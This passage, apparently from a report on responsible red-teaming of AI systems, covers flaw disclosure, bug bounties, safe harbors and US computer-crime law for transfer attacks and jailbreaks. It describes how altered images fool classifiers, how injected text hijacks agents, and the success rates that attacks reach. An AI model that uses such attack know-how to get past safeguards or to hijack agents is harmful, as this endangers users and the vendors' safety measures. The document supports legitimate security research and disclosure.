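Longpre and Appel described a more ambitious plan in 2025, based on a paper with 34 authors. Researchers would use a standard *flaw report* to identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policies it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, they should also state how often the bad output occurs. A *Disclosure Coordination Center* would then send the report to everyone affected, including data suppliers and sites that host models.

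In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built software for part of this plan after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The systems differed widely, with seven fields on one form and 53 on another. Three allowed anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or soon would, although the people who receive reports said they needed to know this.

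FLARE-AI has six required questions and up to 30 in all, and produces a file that other organisations' software can read. Reporting one security flaw to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI requires 17 or 18 answers on three separate forms, so FLARE-AI saves a little typing. Its suggestions of where to send the report probably help more, because many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know these reporting channels existed.

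The software suggests recipients based on the models the reporter names, so someone still has to test whether a flaw found in three vendors' models also affects a fourth vendor's. CERT/CC plans to review the reports it receives through FLARE-AI and, when it sees reason to, arrange disclosure with the other affected companies. McIlvenny says CERT/CC can also assign CVE numbers, although an error in the model itself may not qualify for one under current CVE practice.

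Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the software's release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They described the software as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They had tried prototypes with security researchers but had not yet measured whether the software leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Wider distribution also makes leaks more likely. If each of 12 recipients independently had a 5% chance of leaking a report before the fix, the chance of at least one leak would be about 46% (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI stores no reports itself, though the recipients still keep copies. A reporter can reduce the risk by sending a general warning widely and giving the working attack only to vendors that confirm they need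 it.

Vendors could also warn each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about flaws. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. They add that researchers who report jailbreaks related to dangerous weapons through Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty programmes sign confidentiality agreements that don't clearly allow them to warn a second vendor. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 does allow researchers to warn other vendors.

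### The argument over publication

People who favour publication argue that users can't avoid a danger they don't know about, and that vendors act faster when the public knows about a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give two reasons to doubt that vendors will act on private reports alone. Vendors like to boast that their models withstand testing, so they have an incentive to play down a successful attack. They may also fear that a written record of the flaw would help someone sue them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

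The case against publication is strongest when no fix exists, because a published attack then helps every attacker at once while the vendor can do little with the warning. Longpre and Appel note that transfer increases this risk, since an attack published for one product may also work on others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree about dangerous jailbreaks and oppose posting them on social media before vendors can respond.

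When several vendors share a flaw, the slowest one can determine whether publishing it reduces misuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose attackers misuse one vendor's secret flaw twice a month and the vendor takes a year to fix it, which makes 24 cases of misuse. If publication raises misuse to ten cases a month but gets the flaw fixed in two months, the total is 20, so publication is slightly better. Now suppose three vendors share the flaw. Secrecy leads to 72 cases over the year. If publication makes two vendors fix it in two months but the third does nothing all year, the total is 20 + 20 + 120 = 160, so publication is worse.

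The tester can also publish less. If a description without the working attack puts the same pressure on vendors but raises misuse to only three cases a month, the total falls to 6 + 6 + 36 = 48. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend a similar approach, in which vendors get a limited period to fix the flaw and researchers can then describe their work in general terms but keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. The benefit depends on how hard the attack is to rebuild. The 2023 suffixes were fairly easy to rebuild once the search code was public.

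Academic researchers get some guidance on disclosure from conferences. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main security conferences, has told authors that they should nearly always inform affected vendors, and that waiting 45 to 90 days between telling them and publishing is consistent with their obligations. Authors must also explain in the submitted paper what they have done or will do about the flaw. The main machine-learning conferences give more general instructions. NeurIPS's code of ethics says researchers should consider whether their work could create security risks and suggest protections, and ICML asks for a statement on the work's effects on society. Neither sets a notice period. This difference may help explain why Wang and colleagues, who presented their car tests at a security conference, told all four manufacturers, while the three recent papers on altered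 images describe no contact with vendors in their main text.

### Does it help attackers to know the defence?

A vendor that fixes a shared flaw may want to announce its new defence, and a researcher may want to report which products have one. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied whether such openness helps attackers. They tried nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models. Attackers generally did best when their surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended.

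For one attack, VNI-FGSM, the targets mislabelled the following shares of ImageNet pictures:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the vendor has to reveal its choice, it should defend the model. The attacker will then use a defended surrogate and cause an error rate of 36.41%. If the vendor can keep its choice secret, it does slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. Let q be the probability that it does so. The vendor wants both surrogates to work equally well, so that the attacker gains nothing by picking one over the other:

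58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so openness leaves the vendor 0.34 percentage points worse off. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each attack on two sets of pictures. Openness helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations, by 0.02 to 1.04 points.

They conclude that transparency can harm security, but only slightly, because the vendor loses only the chance to surprise the attacker with an undefended model. A vendor that always defends its model loses nothing in this calculation, because a well-informed attacker would prepare for a defended model anyway. The vendor could even publish q without loss, as long as it kept each actual choice secret.

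Less skilled attackers might gain more from learning that a target is defended. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM raised the error rate of defended targets by 3.40 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.19 points with a defended one. An attacker who would otherwise have chosen the undefended surrogate could therefore gain almost 14 points. The study doesn't cover chat assistants or the release of a working attack, so it doesn't settle the wider argument. It suggests that a researcher can usually mention that a defence exists without helping attackers much, but should think harder before naming a surrogate that defeats it.

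### One picture and three vendors

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, sell models that screen pictures for online marketplaces, and their published terms allow outside testing. B has also released its model's weights. A tester alters a photograph of a banned knife to make all three models describe it as a spoon. In 20 submissions to each model, the altered picture succeeds 18 times on A, 16 on B and 13 on C. The models never describe the original photograph, or a copy with random noise of equal size, as a spoon, so the alteration is very probably the cause.

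Those counts show how reliably one picture works, but they say little about the method. The tester therefore alters 20 other knife photographs the same way, finds that 17 of them mislead A, and keeps all 20 back. The case then runs as follows:

- Day 0: The tester sends the same report to all three companies and proposes publication on day 60. Each company learns that others are affected but not which ones, since that would reveal a competitor's unfixed flaw.
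- Day 3: A and B confirm the flaw. C sends an automatic reply.
- Day 14: C's other addresses have produced no answer, so the tester asks CERT/CC for help.
- Day 15: CERT/CC accepts the case and writes to C. Its own 45 days will also end on day 60.
- Day 30: A starts smoothing pictures before its model receives them, and the reported picture stops working. Five of the 20 withheld pictures still mislead A, so the tester tells A that the fix is incomplete.
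- Day 35: B adds smoothing to its hosted service and publishes instructions for people who run their own copies, though it can't make them follow the instructions.
- Day 53: The tester warns C that publication is a week away.

If CERT/CC had declined the case on day 15, the tester would have lost a second way to reach C but could have kept the same publication date. C has given no reason for a delay, and under Transluce's rules a longer one would require its agreement and a good-faith effort.

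On day 60 the tester publishes the success rates, a general account of the method and the effect of smoothing, but withholds the pictures and the exact surrogates. The hardest decision is whether to name C. Here the tester should, because C's customers can protect themselves by smoothing pictures before they send them or by having a person check doubtful listings. If the tester left C out, marketplaces that use its model would go on trusting it. Attackers would learn which product has no fix, but they would still have to build their own pictures. If customers could do nothing and the likely harm were severe, the tester would have a much better case for not naming C and asking CERT/CC or a regulator to keep trying.

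## Company permission: safe harbors, bounties and terms of service

In the example of the banned knife, all three companies allowed outside testing in their published terms. Real AI companies spread their permission over several documents, which can seem to contradict one another. In one document, for instance, OpenAI forbids users to get around its safety measures, and in another it promises to protect people who research ways to do so. A tester has to work out which document prevails before sending anything to the target. A company that has promised not to sue may still close the tester's account.

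### What to read, and in what order

A tester should read a company's documents in this order:

1. The *scope* lists the products, and often the kinds of flaw, that a testing programme covers.
2. The *program rules* set out how to test, for example which accounts to use and when to stop.
3. The *safe harbor* contains the company's promises to testers who keep to the rules.
4. The *terms of service* are the contract that every user accepts.

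The terms of service come last because companies write them for ordinary users and, read alone, they prohibit most adversarial testing. The other three documents contain exceptions, and the tester needs to know which restrictions remain after those are applied.

OpenAI's terms forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". But OpenAI runs a security bounty, a programme that pays for reports of security flaws. The bounty's rules, as of November 2025, authorise any testing that follows them and take precedence over OpenAI's other agreements. Testers therefore have permission despite the terms, as long as they follow the bounty's rules.

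Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow it. The policy doesn't lift any restriction in the terms of service, so Anthropic could still treat a test as a breach and close the tester's account.

"Out of scope" can mean that the company won't pay for a finding or that it doesn't allow the test at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude jailbreaks and other problems with a model's answers from these bounties. OpenAI promises that its safe harbor still covers research on such problems if the tester follows the policy, so its exclusion mainly affects payment. Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to email them to a separate address. Its safe harbor covers research into "vulnerabilities", but the policy doesn't make clear whether a jailbreak is one, so a tester should ask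 Anthropic before starting.

### Protection from lawsuits and protection from suspension

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI developers and asked companies for two separate promises. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research, and under a *technical safe harbor*, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts for it.

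In their model text for the legal promise, the company treats the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, makes no copyright claim over bypassed technical protections, waives its terms of service for this research only, and speaks up for the researcher if someone else sues. In return, the researcher tests only what is in scope, reports flaws promptly, respects other people's privacy and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period.

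A researcher who has only the legal promise can still lose access to the product. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with the most at Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was studying whether its image generator reproduced other people's work. It gave no warning, explanation or refunds, and the cost to the artist soon reached hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

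They withheld the details of most of the other suspensions to protect the researchers' identities, so outsiders can't judge how many were justified. Their evidence that researchers avoid certain work comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They point out that the discussions leave out people who gave up before they started, so they may understate the problem.

Transfer attacks reduce the risk to the tester's account, because the tester uses the account only to try the finished input. But even a test that sends few requests needs permission.

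Companies have good reason to be wary of technical safe harbors, since a researcher and a criminal may send the same text. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month for attempted jailbreaks, and 20 of them belong to researchers. If 5% of the other account holders falsely claim to be researchers, the company receives 499 false claims and 20 true ones. If it accepted every claim, about 96% of the accounts it reopened would belong to people who had lied.

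Longpre and colleagues suggest pre-registration. Before testing, researchers would fill in a form with their affiliation, API key, topic and timetable. If the company flagged an account with no form, it could suspend it. If there was a form, the company would check three things:

- whether a recognised institution stands behind the account
- whether the flagged requests fit the registered topic and dates
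- whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules

A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within about 30 days.

This would remove most of the false claims in the example, because few criminals would register a project months ahead under a university's name. It would also exclude people with no institution, probably including the artist Midjourney suspended. That conflicts with the same paper's argument that protection should depend on what researchers do rather than who they are. A company could avoid the conflict by accepting registrations from individuals and checking them more closely.

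The other proposal is to let universities and nonprofits choose the researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their API keys. Longpre and colleagues admit that a company could leave its critics off the list of partners, and that their proposals need more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about the risk of misuse.

### Who decides what good faith means

In 2024 both Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies not have this power. They want good faith to be judged afterwards, in court if necessary, by what the researcher did.

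Anthropic kept the phrase in its May 2026 policy, but also says it will generally presume good faith if the tester follows a list of rules. This presumption has some value because most of the rules are specific enough for a tester to show compliance. But Anthropic makes the final decision under this policy, and a company will most want to dispute a researcher's motives when the findings embarrass it.

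A company needs a way to refuse protection to an extortionist who claims to be a researcher. It could do that with a rule against extortion, which Anthropic and OpenAI both have, without also reserving the right to make the final decision in every other dispute.

### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne, which hosts testing programmes for other organisations, tried to standardise the legal promise with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced on 20 January (HackerOne, 2026). Companies had been able to adopt its older Gold Standard Safe Harbor for ordinary security research since 2022. The new one also covers research into problems that may not count as security flaws, such as unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards.

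Organisations that adopt HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* make commitments close to those Longpre and colleagues proposed. They treat good-faith AI research as authorised and promise not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the AI system. If someone else takes legal action, they will, on request, make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

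The adopter also exempts the research from its terms of service and usage policies "on a limited basis", a phrase HackerOne doesn't define. The exemption applies to restrictions that would interfere with the research, so it should cover a ban on bypassing safeguards but probably not the duty to pay for usage. A tester planning thousands of requests would be wise to ask the adopter first.

The framework is mainly a legal safe harbor, because companies that adopt it don't promise to keep researchers' accounts open or to hear appeals. A company that has waived a restriction would have little justification for suspending a researcher who broke it, but an automated system might do so anyway, and the researcher would have no agreed way to get the account back.

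The safe harbor also applies only to research that the tester reports while the programme is active. A tester whose altered pictures all fail may see nothing to report, but should probably send a short note anyway, because the company could otherwise argue that the safe harbor never applied.

In its guidance for companies, HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and that the two sides should turn to common standards if they can't agree. It also says that a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. These protections are stronger than those spelled out in the statement itself, so a researcher in a dispute would have to persuade the company, or a court, to read the statement in light of the guidance.

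HackerOne turns on the older safe harbor by default for new programmes but lets each company choose whether to adopt the new one. Companies that adopt it get a badge on their programme page, but adoption doesn't add any product to the programme's scope.

HackerOne named no adopters in its launch announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the framework. In the record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy on HackerOne's site, the fields for the AI safe harbor and the older safe harbor are both blank, which could just mean that nobody filled them in. The policy's own safe harbor is narrower than HackerOne's and lets Anthropic decide whether a tester acted in good faith. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, a different platform. There is no good public evidence that either company has adopted the framework, so a tester should look for the badge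 instead of assuming that every HackerOne customer has one.

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI, for example, chooses the members of its own tester network and commissions their work, sometimes for only five to ten hours a year. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

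### OpenAI's bounty for safety flaws

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for flaws that could cause harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around its account restrictions and harmful actions by its *agents*, products that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing the web. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions, and pays up to $7,500.

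ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that any account used as the victim must be a test account that the researcher owns, and that the test must not put real accounts at risk.

When an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent to make it do something harmful or leak the user's information, the hijack must also be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a required number of attempts, which matters near the threshold because ten successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. A tester would need at least 15 successes in 20 to show with reasonable confidence that the true rate exceeds 50%.

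The threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack on an OpenAI agent that worked 44% of the time, as the plain English instruction did on Le Chat, would fall below the threshold. Even an attack that worked 10% of the time could hijack 1,000 agents if 10,000 agents read a web page containing it. OpenAI could keep the threshold for most reports and make an exception for attacks that can reach many users.

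General jailbreaks are out of scope, such as getting a model to use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the researcher can identify specific steps to fix it.

OpenAI told researchers that it wants to pay for bug fixes and can't reward requests for general product improvements. In its security rules, OpenAI adds that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. That is true of many jailbreaks, as the 2023 suffixes showed, and it's a fair reason to spend bounty money elsewhere. But this policy also steers unpaid researchers away from flaws with no easy fix, which may be the ones that most need outside study.

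### Programmes that want jailbreaks

Both companies pay for some jailbreaks in programmes that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted researchers get free access, for authorised testing only, to a version of Anthropic's latest model with its live safeguards. This probably solves much of the account problem, because Anthropic expects harmful requests on that version.

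OpenAI has a similar bounty for biological risks, with GPT-5.6 as the model in scope on the page as it stood in August 2026. The main differences between the four programmes are:

| Programme | Who can take part | Jailbreaks | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions | After OpenAI's approval, which it aims to give within 90 days |
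| OpenAI, biological risks | Selected applicants | Included if they concern biological risks | Confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Public | Excluded, but accepted by email | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic, Model Safety | Selected applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Only with Anthropic's consent |

Researchers who join Anthropic's Model Safety programme get clear permission to test, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy is easier to defend for a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon than for most other flaws. But the agreement may also keep researchers from warning other vendors. In its public bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. It could make the same promise in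 the Model Safety programme and still require researchers to keep their findings secret from everyone except the affected vendors.

The developer Cohere took a simpler approach. Its usage policy, which Longpre and colleagues examined in 2024, let users run adversarial attacks if they immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the results responsibly. Users didn't need to apply or ask whether a bounty covered the flaw. But Cohere had to trust them to report, and the policy wasn't a full legal safe harbor.

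### An altered picture sent from the tester's own account

Suppose a tester alters a photograph of a butterfly so that an OpenAI assistant describes a bedroom with cats, then uploads it from their own account. Using their own account complies with OpenAI's account rule, and the company's safe harbor covers research on model issues. The picture probably won't earn a reward, because a wrong description does no obvious harm, but the tester can report it through OpenAI's form for model behaviour.

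The picture may not break the ban on bypassing safety measures, since describing a butterfly correctly isn't a safety measure. A picture altered to get forbidden material past a filter would break it, and the tester would then depend on the safe harbor. Anthropic's legal promise is less certain to cover the same test on its products, because the company invites reports of model safety problems and a wrong description of a butterfly is barely one. A company that adopts HackerOne's framework would have authorised the test if the tester acted in good faith and reported it, because the framework's definition of research includes looking for an "unintended outcome".

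One picture can prove that a flaw exists, but measuring a success rate takes many more. Anthropic tells testers to exploit a vulnerability no further than they need to prove it, and it prohibits tools that generate substantial traffic. A study with 100 pictures might exceed these limits under a strict reading, although the pictures harm nobody. But OpenAI's 50% rule requires testers of agents to repeat an attack. A tester who wants to measure a success rate should first agree with the company on the number of requests, and should use the API because OpenAI's ordinary terms forbid users from extracting output automatically.

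### A test that involves another user's data

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic permits testers to target another user's data. OpenAI restricts testers to their own accounts unless it authorises otherwise, so a friend's consent isn't enough. Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise the security or confidentiality of any account but the tester's own. HackerOne's framework is unlikely to help, since it requires testers to avoid harm to individuals and lists removing sensitive data as probable bad faith.

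A tester must not post the attack on a public website to see whether real users paste it into their assistants, because that would make strangers the victims. The tester can learn almost as much by opening two accounts, one as attacker and one as victim, and filling the victim's account with invented details like those Fu and colleagues used on Le Chat.

If testers come across someone else's data by accident, they should stop and report it at once. OpenAI requires them to delete all copies, and Anthropic doesn't allow them to keep any. Their report should therefore describe the data without reproducing it.

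### A product built on someone else's model

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant on an AI developer's model, has adopted HackerOne's framework and lists the assistant as in scope. The shop can authorise tests of its own website, instructions and tools, but not of the developer's model. HackerOne's statement covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, and states that it does not bind third parties. The shop may control how its assistant uses the model, but that doesn't entitle it to waive the developer's terms.

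The attack also reaches the developer through the shop's account. If its monitoring flags a series of jailbreaks, the developer may suspend the shop, and the assistant would stop working for every customer. OpenAI's safety bounty has a related rule for MCP, a standard way of connecting assistants to outside tools. Anyone who tests MCP connections for flaws must comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

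A tester can stay within the shop's part of the system by, for example, using a harmless instruction to check whether the assistant displays images from outside addresses. To test the model itself, the tester can open an account with the developer and follow the developer's programme. If the flaw appears only when the shop's part and the model are combined, the tester needs permission from both companies.

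The shop can also protect the tester after the test. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises in its bounty terms to share details of a report with an affected third party only after it has told the researcher and the third party has committed not to take legal action against the researcher. It also won't share the researcher's identity without written permission. If the shop made the same promises, it could warn the developer without exposing the tester to a lawsuit from a company that never agreed to the test.

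## United States law

No single American law covers transfer attacks, and a tester's legal risk depends on which of four things they are doing: building a surrogate offline, collecting the target's outputs to train one, sending the target an altered input, or publishing the results. Two federal laws come up repeatedly: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is the main law against hacking, and section 1201 of the copyright statute, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

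| Act | Main legal risks | What is settled and what is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Building a surrogate offline | Copyright in the training data, model licences | Hacking law doesn't apply. Courts are still working out when training is fair use. |
| Collecting outputs | Contract, trade secrets, CFAA | Companies can enforce their terms as contracts. How trade-secret law treats a surrogate is mostly inference. |
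| Sending an altered input | CFAA, section 1201, contract | A forbidden purpose alone doesn't break the CFAA. That a wrong answer isn't "damage" is inference. |
| Publishing | Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets, section 1201 | Agreements bind the people who sign them. How the law treats attack code is mostly inference. |

This is general information and not legal advice. A tester with a particular project in mind should ask a lawyer.

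### Building a surrogate offline

A tester who downloads a public model and attacks it on their own computer hasn't accessed anyone else's computer, so the CFAA doesn't prohibit the test. Section 1201 is also unlikely to be an obstacle. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records no example of the section hindering research on open models. It also quotes a paper's explanation that independent researchers favour Meta's open models because nobody can close their accounts for breaking the usage rules.

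Training a surrogate from scratch may raise a copyright question if the data includes copyrighted pictures or text. In 2025 one federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Another rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence for using summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing research tool. The US government has since argued in the litigation over OpenAI's training data that training a language model on copyrighted text is by itself fair use, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026). That argument doesn't bind the court, and it concerns training on text, not copying a model. A small research surrogate should have a better claim to fair use than Ross did, because it doesn't compete with the owner of the data.

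### Who exceeds authorized access

Section 1030(a)(2)(C) of the CFAA makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The provision covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The first phrase applies to people who have no permission to use the computer, and the second to people who have some permission but go beyond it. For years courts disagreed about how a customer could exceed authorized access.

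Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, counted four federal appeals courts that took a broad view of the offence and three that took a narrow one. On the broad view, a customer could commit the offence by using a service for a purpose its terms prohibited. On the narrow view, the customer also had to get past a technological barrier to information they weren't allowed to see for any purpose. Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would take the narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States*.

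Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, took money to search a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from parts of the computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The majority warned that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

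It is fairly safe to infer that a customer who sends an altered photograph through the ordinary upload page is in much the same position as Van Buren. The customer is allowed to use the page, and the company objects only to their reason for using it.

The Court treated access as a gate that is either up or down, but didn't decide whether a contract can lower the gate or only technology can. A ban on "reverse engineering" looks like a limit on what customers do with a service. A term such as "people we have banned may not use this service" looks much more like a gate that is down.

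In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop. Breaking the terms of use had not been enough by itself. A tester whose account has been closed therefore takes a serious risk by opening a second one after the company's lawyers have written to them personally. The tester's legal position is less clear if the account was suspended automatically and no such letter was sent.

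Opening the new account under an invented name may add to the risk. Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, think the risks under the CFAA and section 1201 are now better understood and in some respects much smaller. They are more concerned about anti-fraud laws, which can affect research that relies on deception.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the closest case about academic research. The researchers planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the CFAA. He then dismissed the case as moot because the researchers faced no prosecution for their plans. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but it fits well with *Van Buren*, decided a year later.

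### When a wrong answer counts as damage

The CFAA's damage provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), applies to anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Damage means any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with so many requests that it stops working, is a standard example.

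Siva Kumar and colleagues applied both provisions to a customer of a paid image-recognition service:

| Attack | Access, narrow view | Access, broad view | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a misleading input | No | No | No |
| Copying the model through its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Working out private training data | No | Possible | No |
| Making the model do a different job | No | Yes | Yes |
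| Corrupting the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Exploiting ordinary software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most transfer attacks use the methods in the top two rows of the table. *Van Buren* left little support for the broad reading of the CFAA, so using a model's answers to copy it seems less likely to violate the statute than it did in 2020.

The ruling probably matters even more to people who test chat assistants. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that misleading inputs would not be an offence under the broad view, but they assumed terms of service based on Google's, which banned reverse engineering and disruption and didn't mention fooling the model. OpenAI's terms now ban bypassing safety measures, so a jailbreak that did this could have been a federal offence under the broad view.

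Their answers on damage are harder to reconcile. They say a misleading input causes no damage because it tricks the system into a wrong response but leaves its data and software intact. But they also say an attacker causes damage by making an image classifier do a different job, such as counting squares. That attack also uses special queries and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It may be misuse, but if a misleading input doesn't impair the system, it is hard to see why this attack would. Their answer for misleading inputs seems better, and *Van Buren* gives it slight support, because the Court said the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files.

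Some transfer attacks come closer to damage. In tests by Morgulis and colleagues, printed signs froze a car's recognition system, which plainly affected its availability. The researchers were driving the car themselves on a test track. Someone who put up such a sign to freeze the systems in strangers' cars would have a weaker defense, although a court might doubt that a printed sign "transmits" anything.

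AI agents create a similar problem, because an input that makes an agent delete a customer's files has impaired data even if the agent's model is unchanged. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote about classifiers that only returned an answer, so their "No" doesn't cover this case. The number of requests can also matter. Papernot and colleagues' 6,400 queries wouldn't strain a large cloud service, but bulk email that overwhelmed a recipient's systems has led to a claim under the damage provision.

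Section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires the person to intend the damage, so a tester who crashes a service by accident hasn't committed that offence. Other parts of the damage provision cover reckless and accidental damage, but only by people who accessed the computer without authorization.

The CFAA also lets victims sue. A company usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of responding to an offence. If two engineers each spent 30 hours investigating a tester's jailbreaks, at $100 an hour, the $6,000 cost would meet the threshold. The threshold is therefore a weak safeguard for testers. The company would still have to prove that the tester had violated the Act, so testers have to rely mainly on the narrow meaning of authorization and damage.

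### The Justice Department's promise

On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge *good-faith security research* under the CFAA. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must design the work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve the safety of the class of devices or services to which the computer belongs, or of their users. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes the policy's operative sentence, which requires evidence of both the person's conduct and their intent.

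An attack that gets malicious email past a spam filter easily fits the definition. It is less clear whether a picture that makes an assistant mistake a butterfly for a bedroom with cats reveals a "security flaw". The department also said that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a federal charge. That applies whether or not the person is doing security research, so it may be more useful to someone studying bias or odd mistakes. One of the department's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which the researchers in *Sandvig* had planned to do.

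Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links these limits to *Van Buren*. The policy also resolves part of the question the Court left open, at least for federal prosecutors. Under it, they should focus on people who had no authorization at all, or who knew that part of a computer was closed to them and entered it anyway, for example to read someone else's email.

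The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute good-faith security research doesn't protect people who look for flaws to extort money from the owner. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If that section advises against the charge, they must at least inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes need the Deputy's approval.

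The policy binds neither private companies nor state prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy doesn't affect civil CFAA claims, so an AI company could sue a tester even if the department would not charge them. Every state also has its own computer-crime law. The department can change its policy without asking Congress, and it has moved the 2022 announcement to an archive with a warning that the contents may be outdated. This doesn't repeal the policy, but a tester should check the current version before relying on it.

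### The 2024 petition for AI research

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201's ban on getting around access controls, acting on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would let researchers get around access controls on generative AI models to study bias.

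HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and a group of academics supported him and asked for a wider exemption covering other harmful outputs. They argued that the security exemption might not protect people who test models for discrimination, since discrimination may not count as a security flaw. AI companies could also stop research by closing accounts, limiting requests or blocking prompts, and fear of a lawsuit made this worse. The supporters said the research needed little or no copying of protected work and would help companies correct their systems.

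The opponents were a software trade association, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators II. They said the proposal was too early for such a new technology and so broad that it could cover disc players containing AI. Their best argument was that the supporters hadn't identified any digital lock they needed to break. The companies' terms of service stopped the research, and the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract.

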